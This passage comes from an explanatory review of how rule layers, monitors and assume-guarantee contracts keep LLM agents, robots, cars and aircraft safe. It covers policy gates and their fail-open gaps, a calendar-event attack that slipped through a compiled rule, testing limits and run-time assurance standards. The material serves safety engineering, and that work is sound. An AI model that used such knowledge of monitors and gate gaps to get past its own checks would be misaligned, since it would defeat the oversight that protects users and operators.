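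Some integrated systems keep their rules in a planner, or in an output layer added after training, where developers can change them as easily as those in a gate. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) puts translated accounting rules in a model's prompt, where they are also easy to replace, but nothing forces the model to follow them. If a rule is wrong, a network trained with a penalty for breaking it can still learn exceptions from correct examples, while a gate with the same rule will refuse every exception.

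Rules need upkeep even if nobody finds a mistake, because policies and tools change. Recompiling the airline policy takes NOMOS 40 calls to a language model, but people must add any new conditions to its list. NOMOS checks arguments only during compilation, so if a developer later renames a tool's argument, a rule could start blocking everything or nothing.

Recompiling an unchanged policy can also produce different rules. One version of the travel rules let the agent create a calendar event if the user had asked for any change, which let an attack through. Another version, which required the user to have named the event, would have stopped the attack. Developers should compare each new set of rules with the old one and replay recorded conversations before installing it.

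### Allow or refuse when a check fails

A check may crash, lack a fact it needs, or find no rule that applies. Developers have to decide in advance what happens in each case. Like Reddy and colleagues' gates, the in-car assistant from *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* fails open, so an action can go ahead if the check on it crashes. The assistant also has no compiled check for parts of the policy that its compiler missed.

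NOMOS treats missing facts differently depending on the type of rule. A rule such as "Block unless the user has confirmed" blocks the call if there is no record of confirmation, but a rule such as "Block if the ticket is basic economy" allows the call if the ticket type is missing. The compiler therefore prefers the first form for confirmations and authorisations.

The same choice arises when the enforcement software cannot express part of a rule. Habib and colleagues loaded their rules into software that could not test conditions such as "until registration closes". With these conditions ignored, 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%) allowed access at times the policy did not. They recommend leaving these permissions out, so that the software refuses access unless another program has checked the condition.

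The better default depends on the cost of each error. Suppose a fraction p of calls are forbidden, a forbidden call costs L, and refusing a permitted one costs D. When the gate cannot tell them apart, refusing is cheaper on average if

pL > (1 − p)D

If 1% of cancellation requests are forbidden, a wrongful cancellation costs $300 and a needless refusal costs $5, then allowing a request costs $3 on average and refusing it costs $4.95, so the gate should allow it. For a transfer that could lose $5,000, allowing costs $50 on average at the same 1% rate, so the gate should refuse. If attackers can make the check crash, a much larger share of the calls that arrive during a crash will be forbidden, and refusing is safer even for small amounts.

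## How is a safety claim made for the whole system?

A gate that never makes a mistake can still be part of an unsafe system, because the system also includes sensors, databases, a model, and software that carries out the decision. Engineers can rarely analyse all of these at once, so they usually make a claim about each part and then work out what the claims imply together.

### Combining claims about separate parts

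The standard method is assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part has a contract, which states what the part guarantees and what it assumes about its inputs and surroundings. The contracts fit together if each part's guarantee covers what the next part assumes. For a car with the LiDAR safety layer from the section on misread facts, the contracts might be:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
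| Obstacle detector | The LiDAR works | It reports every obstacle at least 0.7 m high within 50 m |
| Braking monitor | It receives those reports, the obstacle is stationary, and the car's speed is at most 24 m/s | It orders full braking in time |
| Brakes | They receive the order and the road is dry | They slow the car by 6 m/s every second |

Together, these contracts guarantee that the car stops before it hits such an obstacle, as long as the LiDAR works, the road is dry and the car keeps to the speed limit. On a wet road, the assumption in the brakes' contract is false, so the combined guarantee no longer applies, even though every part still meets its contract.

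Often a part delivers its guarantee only with some probability. If A, B and C are the events that the three parts deliver theirs, the chain rule gives the probability that all three do:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If each of the three factors is 99%, their product is about 97%. This calculation doesn't require the failures to be independent, but engineers must measure each later factor on the inputs that the earlier parts deliver. A braking monitor that works 99% of the time with perfect obstacle positions may do worse when the detector's positions are half a metre off.

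If engineers know only each part's overall failure rate, they can use the union bound, by which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. If three parts each fail 1% of the time, the system fails at most 3% of the time. If the failures always coincide, the system fails only 1% of the time, so its reliability is between 97% and 99%. The bound also covers repeated decisions. If a gate makes a mistake on one call in 10,000, an agent that makes 20 calls per task will encounter a mistake in at most one task in 500.

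### Backups and shared causes of failure

In the example above, every part has to work. A backup matters only when something else has failed, and simply multiplying failure rates can make a system with backups look much safer than it is. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss 1% of pedestrians. If the misses were independent, both sensors would miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 times.

Now suppose that thick fog blinds both sensors in 0.1% of encounters and that their other misses are independent. Each sensor still misses 1% overall, but the probability that both miss is

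0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00901² ≈ 0.00108

or about 1 in 925, which is 11 times the naive figure. The LiDAR misses only 1% of all pedestrians but almost 11% of those that the camera has missed, and the second figure is the one that matters for a backup.

The same calculation applies to a rule layer. The rate of harm is the rate at which the model proposes dangerous actions, multiplied by the probability that the layer fails to stop one. If a learned controller proposes a dangerous command once in 100 hours and the layer misses one such command in 10,000, harm occurs about once in a million hours. The quality of the model still matters, because a controller that proposed dangerous commands a hundred times less often would reduce the harm by the same factor if the layer's miss rate stayed the same. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the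 main controller.

Engineers can reduce shared causes of failure by making the parts different. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, lists several ways, including using separate teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors. Running a second copy of the same network on another computer protects against a broken chip but not against a gap in the training data.

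### How much testing can show

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each independent trial. The probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough failure-free trials to bring this probability down to 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
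|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| Below 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

If one trial fails, the third row requires about 47,000 trials instead of about 30,000. By this measure, the airline cancellation gate's 161 correct refusals support only the claim that fewer than 1.8% of its refusals are wrong. Reading the gate's code and comparing it with the policy can provide much stronger evidence.

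Testing alone cannot practically show that the most serious failures are rare enough. Hobbs and colleagues report that in commercial aviation, a failure is considered "extremely improbable" when its probability is one in a billion per flight hour. To support that figure with failure-free flights alone, 1,000 aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 340 years.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. If testers run 300 scenarios 100 times each and the result depends mostly on the scenario, the 30,000 runs give only about as much evidence as 300 independent trials. ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that statistical testing gives a confidence interval for the error rate rather than a hard upper limit, and only if the test data are similar enough to what the system will encounter. It suggests including rare but serious events in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency.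 This finds more of the dangerous failures, but testers must then reweight the results to estimate how often the system would fail in normal use.

Replacing the model makes the old test results much less relevant. A proof about a rule layer that works with any model remains valid, but engineers have to measure how often the new model relies on the layer.

### Do language-model agents need three layers?

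*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single layer can certify an agent's intent, its environment and its physical motion. In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents, bring water if they need it, and not disturb anyone's rest.

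| Layer | When it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | Reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours |
| Operational | After it reads its sensors but before it moves | Block the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | While it moves | Stop when a resident steps into the corridor |

The argument depends on when information becomes available. Two runs can have the same request and plan, but a procedure may be under way in Room 15 in only one. A check based only on the plan must give both runs the same verdict, so it will either permit an unsafe visit or forbid a safe one. Similarly, two runs can begin in identical surroundings, but a resident may step in front of the robot in only one. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a design with fewer than three separate stages either omits a necessary check or hides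 three stages inside one component.

The point about timing is correct, since no check can use a fact that doesn't exist yet. But a single program could still run every check at the right time, examining the plan, then the sensor readings, then the motion. Bensalem and colleagues would count this as three hidden layers, which makes their claim partly a matter of definition. Their objection to hiding the layers is stronger, because without clear boundaries nobody can measure each factor in the chain rule or audit one stage separately.

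The division also fits robots better than software agents. It assumes that the first layer can decide whether a plan follows the policy before the agent observes anything. The airline's policy depends on whether the customer has already flown, so its gate has to consult the database, and it can check the request and the facts together just before the call runs. The airline's agent also has no physical motion for a third layer to control.

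Bensalem and colleagues illustrate the mathematics by assuming that the layers succeed 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. They chose these numbers with other systems' results in mind, but did not measure them on a care robot.

| Calculation | Probability that all three layers succeed |
|---|---|
| Union bound | At least 77.0% |
| Simple product, assuming independence | 78.7% |
| Each pair fails together 2% of the time, and all three 0.4% | 82.6% |
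| Chain rule, with later layers at 94% and 96% after earlier successes | 85.7% |

The paper describes the methods in the last two rows as exact, but their answers differ because their assumptions conflict. If the first two layers fail together 2% of the time, they both succeed 87% of the time. The second layer then succeeds in 87/95, or 91.6%, of the cases that pass the first, not 94%.

Another formula contains a more serious mistake. It adds the three pairwise overlaps to the union bound and gives 83.0%, which the paper calls a lower bound. The result is an upper bound, because the formula doesn't subtract the cases in which all three layers fail. The exact figure under the same assumptions is 82.6%, so anyone who used the formula to certify a system could overstate the system's safety.

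Overlapping failures raise the system's success rate here because all three layers have to succeed and, for fixed failure rates, failures that coincide affect fewer runs in total. Overlaps have the opposite effect on a backup, so engineers have to know how the parts are arranged before they can decide whether assuming independence is cautious or reckless. A weak layer also limits the value of improving the others. If the operational layer works only 75% of the time, the whole system can't do better than that.

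Bensalem and colleagues regard training the model itself to be safe as complementary to using contracts, because learning can handle complicated inputs while contracts make it possible to certify the parts. They prefer yes-or-no guarantees to probabilistic ones where possible, but argue that a whole system can't have a yes-or-no guarantee when its model samples its outputs and its sensors are noisy. The two kinds of guarantee can work together, since a gate can apply its rule with certainty to facts that are only probably right.

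They also acknowledge that three checks take time, so the proposal suits agents that plan slowly enough to wait for them. Their framework needs a separate measure of usefulness, because a layer that blocks every action would meet any safety target.

Bensalem and colleagues report no experiments. They cite a 2024 benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove their argument. Estimating the probabilities is also an unsolved problem, because each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps and several layers may use the same language model. They say that no existing statistical method handles all these complications together, so their formulas are not yet ready to certify a deployed system.

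### Verifying a network and its rules together

Engineers can sometimes analyse the network and the rules together instead of combining separate estimates. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, do this for systems in which neural networks supply probabilities to logical rules. They compile the rules into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications, as in the section on model outputs, and attach it to the networks. Existing software for verifying neural networks can then process the networks and the circuit together.

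The aim is to prove that small changes to an image can't reverse the system's conclusion. The software starts with a range of possible values for each pixel and calculates the resulting range at every later step. In one example, two networks examine an image from a car's dashboard camera. One decides whether to brake or accelerate, and the other looks for a red light or a car in front. The rule is that the car must brake if it sees either one. The probability that it obeys is

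brake + accelerate × (1 − red light) × (1 − car in front)

Suppose that, for all permitted changes to the image, the networks' probabilities stay within these ranges:

| Output | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Accelerate | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Red light | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Car in front | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The calculated minimum is 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.648. This is above 0.5, so the software proves that the conclusion holds for every permitted change. The true minimum is higher, at 0.792, because "brake" and "accelerate" must add up to 1 and can't both take their lowest values. Underestimating the minimum in this way won't make the method prove a false conclusion, though it may leave some true ones unproved.

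Finding the exact range is much harder. With n uncertain network outputs, the software may have to try all 2ⁿ combinations of their highest and lowest values. Manginas and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even once the rules have been compiled into a circuit, and harder still if the task includes compiling them. They tested both approaches on sums of handwritten digits. With five digits and a small permitted change, the approximate method proved 76.7% of the examples robust, and a method that calculated the rules' part exactly proved 78.3%. When the permitted change was ten times larger, the exact method didn't finish any five-digit example in 72 hours.

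The researchers then ran tests on real driving images of 240 by 320 pixels, using two six-layer networks. The approximate method took about 0.09 seconds per image.

| Largest change to any pixel | Images proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, every change in the table is smaller than one brightness level in an ordinary digital image, which is about 0.004. The method could not rule out that the changes in the last row would fool the networks, but it did not show that they would. These proofs are still far from covering rain, glare or a dirty lens.

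The verified property also concerns agreement between the two networks, so the system can satisfy its rules while misreading the road, as with reasoning shortcuts. For example, if one network misses a red light and the other accelerates the car, the rule counts as obeyed.

### An agenda for physical systems

Because of limits like these, some researchers want to concentrate proofs on the parts of a system that can support them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a programme of work of this kind for vehicles, drones and other robots that use large pretrained models. The paper builds on discussions at a research seminar and reports no new results.

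The plan requires a network to pass much more information to the rules. A perception network that reports "pedestrian" should also report the evidence for that answer, the place and time to which it applies, its uncertainty, and the conditions in which it is reliable. If those conditions don't hold, the network should report "unknown" so that the next component doesn't treat a guess as a fact.

Every translation needs its own check. A system may turn an image into a list of objects, a traffic law into a formula, and the formula into a monitor. A mistake in any of these steps can make a later proof irrelevant, even if the output is in the right format. Clear contracts help when developers replace a component. If they can show that the new network satisfies the old contract and that the translations around it still work, they may not need to verify the whole system again.

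Zheng and colleagues also propose testing combinations of objects, events and known hazards, especially near the limits of the contracts. They don't want testers to rely only on how many of a network's neurons a test activates, because earlier research found that activating more neurons doesn't necessarily reveal more faults. Engineers can also use these tests to set a monitor's thresholds, such as the level of uncertainty at which a car should slow down. A threshold chosen this way is supported only by those tests, even if engineers have proved that the monitor's code is correct.

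While the system runs, a Simplex monitor would take control away from the learned controller whenever the assumptions behind the safety argument failed.

### The aircraft standard

The standards organisation ASTM already describes a similar arrangement for aircraft in F3269-21, or ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote it with drones in mind. A "complex function", which may be a neural network, has not gone through the usual process of aviation assurance. Four other components have to meet whatever level of assurance the aircraft's safety assessment requires:

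- An input manager checks the incoming data.
- A safety monitor decides whether the complex function may stay in control.
- A recovery function takes over when it may not.
- A switch sends the chosen command to the aircraft.

This is the Simplex design with explicit protection for the monitor's inputs. The monitor and the recovery function are not allowed to use unassured data directly. If a network estimates the aircraft's altitude, for example, the input manager might first compare the estimate with independently measured climb rates. This addresses the problem of a separate layer that depends on the model for its information.

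The standard distinguishes the limit that the aircraft must not cross from the threshold at which the monitor intervenes. Suppose the minimum altitude is 500 feet and the monitor acts at 700. Falling below 700 feet triggers a recovery, while falling below 500 counts as a failure of the whole safety system. The system covers only situations in which the monitor can detect the danger and a recovery function can deal with it. For example, it doesn't cover a dive that the monitor detects when the aircraft is flying too slowly to pull up.

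ASTM presents this approach as an alternative to assuring the complex function at design time. Developers can use software whose source code is unavailable and upgrade it after certification with fewer changes to the approval. The four surrounding components still need conventional evidence, so much of the work shifts to them.

Following the standard does not guarantee approval. ASTM notes that when it wrote F3269-21, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with such functions. *Run Time Assurance for Aircraft Systems*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the revision, with contributions from employees of the US Federal Aviation Administration, the German Aerospace Center and Boeing. Their involvement shows that regulators and manufacturers took an interest in the approach, but it is not evidence that a particular aircraft is safe.

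### Standards for functional safety

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers a wider range of machinery. Functional safety concerns the parts of a system that must work correctly to reduce a risk, such as an emergency stop. The report classifies an AI component partly by its role:

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and able to make automatic decisions |
| A2 | Part of that system, but unable to make automatic decisions, for example in diagnostics |
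| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the system |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside it, and too well separated to affect it |

It also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no adequate methods were known when the report appeared. Deep-learning models are usually Class II or III.

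At Level D, engineers can apply the existing approach to risk reduction whatever the class. The report gives a hypervisor as an example of sufficient separation, and Nesti and colleagues used one to isolate the network from the safety code on their pendulum and rover. A learned controller that often triggers the emergency brakes might be at Level C, because it changes how often the safety function has to act. A network that detects pedestrians for the braking rule would be at Level A1, and if it belonged to Class III, the report would offer no accepted way to justify it.

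This classification favours a well-separated rule layer over an integrated system, because the safety argument can depend on a conventional layer alone, without the network. However, according to the report, the layer should not be too strict. If the permitted range is very narrow, the learned component will only imitate the limiter, and there is little reason to have a learned component.

The technical report gives information and examples rather than requirements. It says that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. A three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute, describes the first part as requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. These requirements cover both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that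 protect a system using AI. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part as guidance. The third part will contain examples, and the comment period on the committee draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026.

### Safe distances on the road

Standards like these describe how to organise a safety argument, but someone still has to define safe behaviour. For road vehicles, researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems, proposed a set of formulas in 2017 called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The formula for a car following another in the same lane gives a minimum gap of

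d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes, with a deceleration of at most B. The car behind keeps accelerating at up to a during its response time ρ, then brakes with a deceleration of at least b.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second. The response time is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. The minimum gap is

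10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

With this gap, the car behind can always stop in time if the assumptions hold. If the car in front can brake at 10 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 45.4 metres. Assuming that other cars can brake harder gives more protection but leaves larger gaps, which other drivers may move into.

A rule layer can apply the formula to any learned planner. This is an assume-guarantee contract in which some of the assumptions concern other drivers. It does not rule out every crash, since a car that keeps the right distance can still be hit from behind. The proposal came from a company with a commercial interest in automated driving, but anyone can check the mathematics. Checking whether the braking figures suit real traffic requires measurements on the road. The formula also takes the gap and both speeds as given. If the sensors overestimate the gap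 by five metres, the car will follow five metres too closely while its rule layer reports that the distance is safe.
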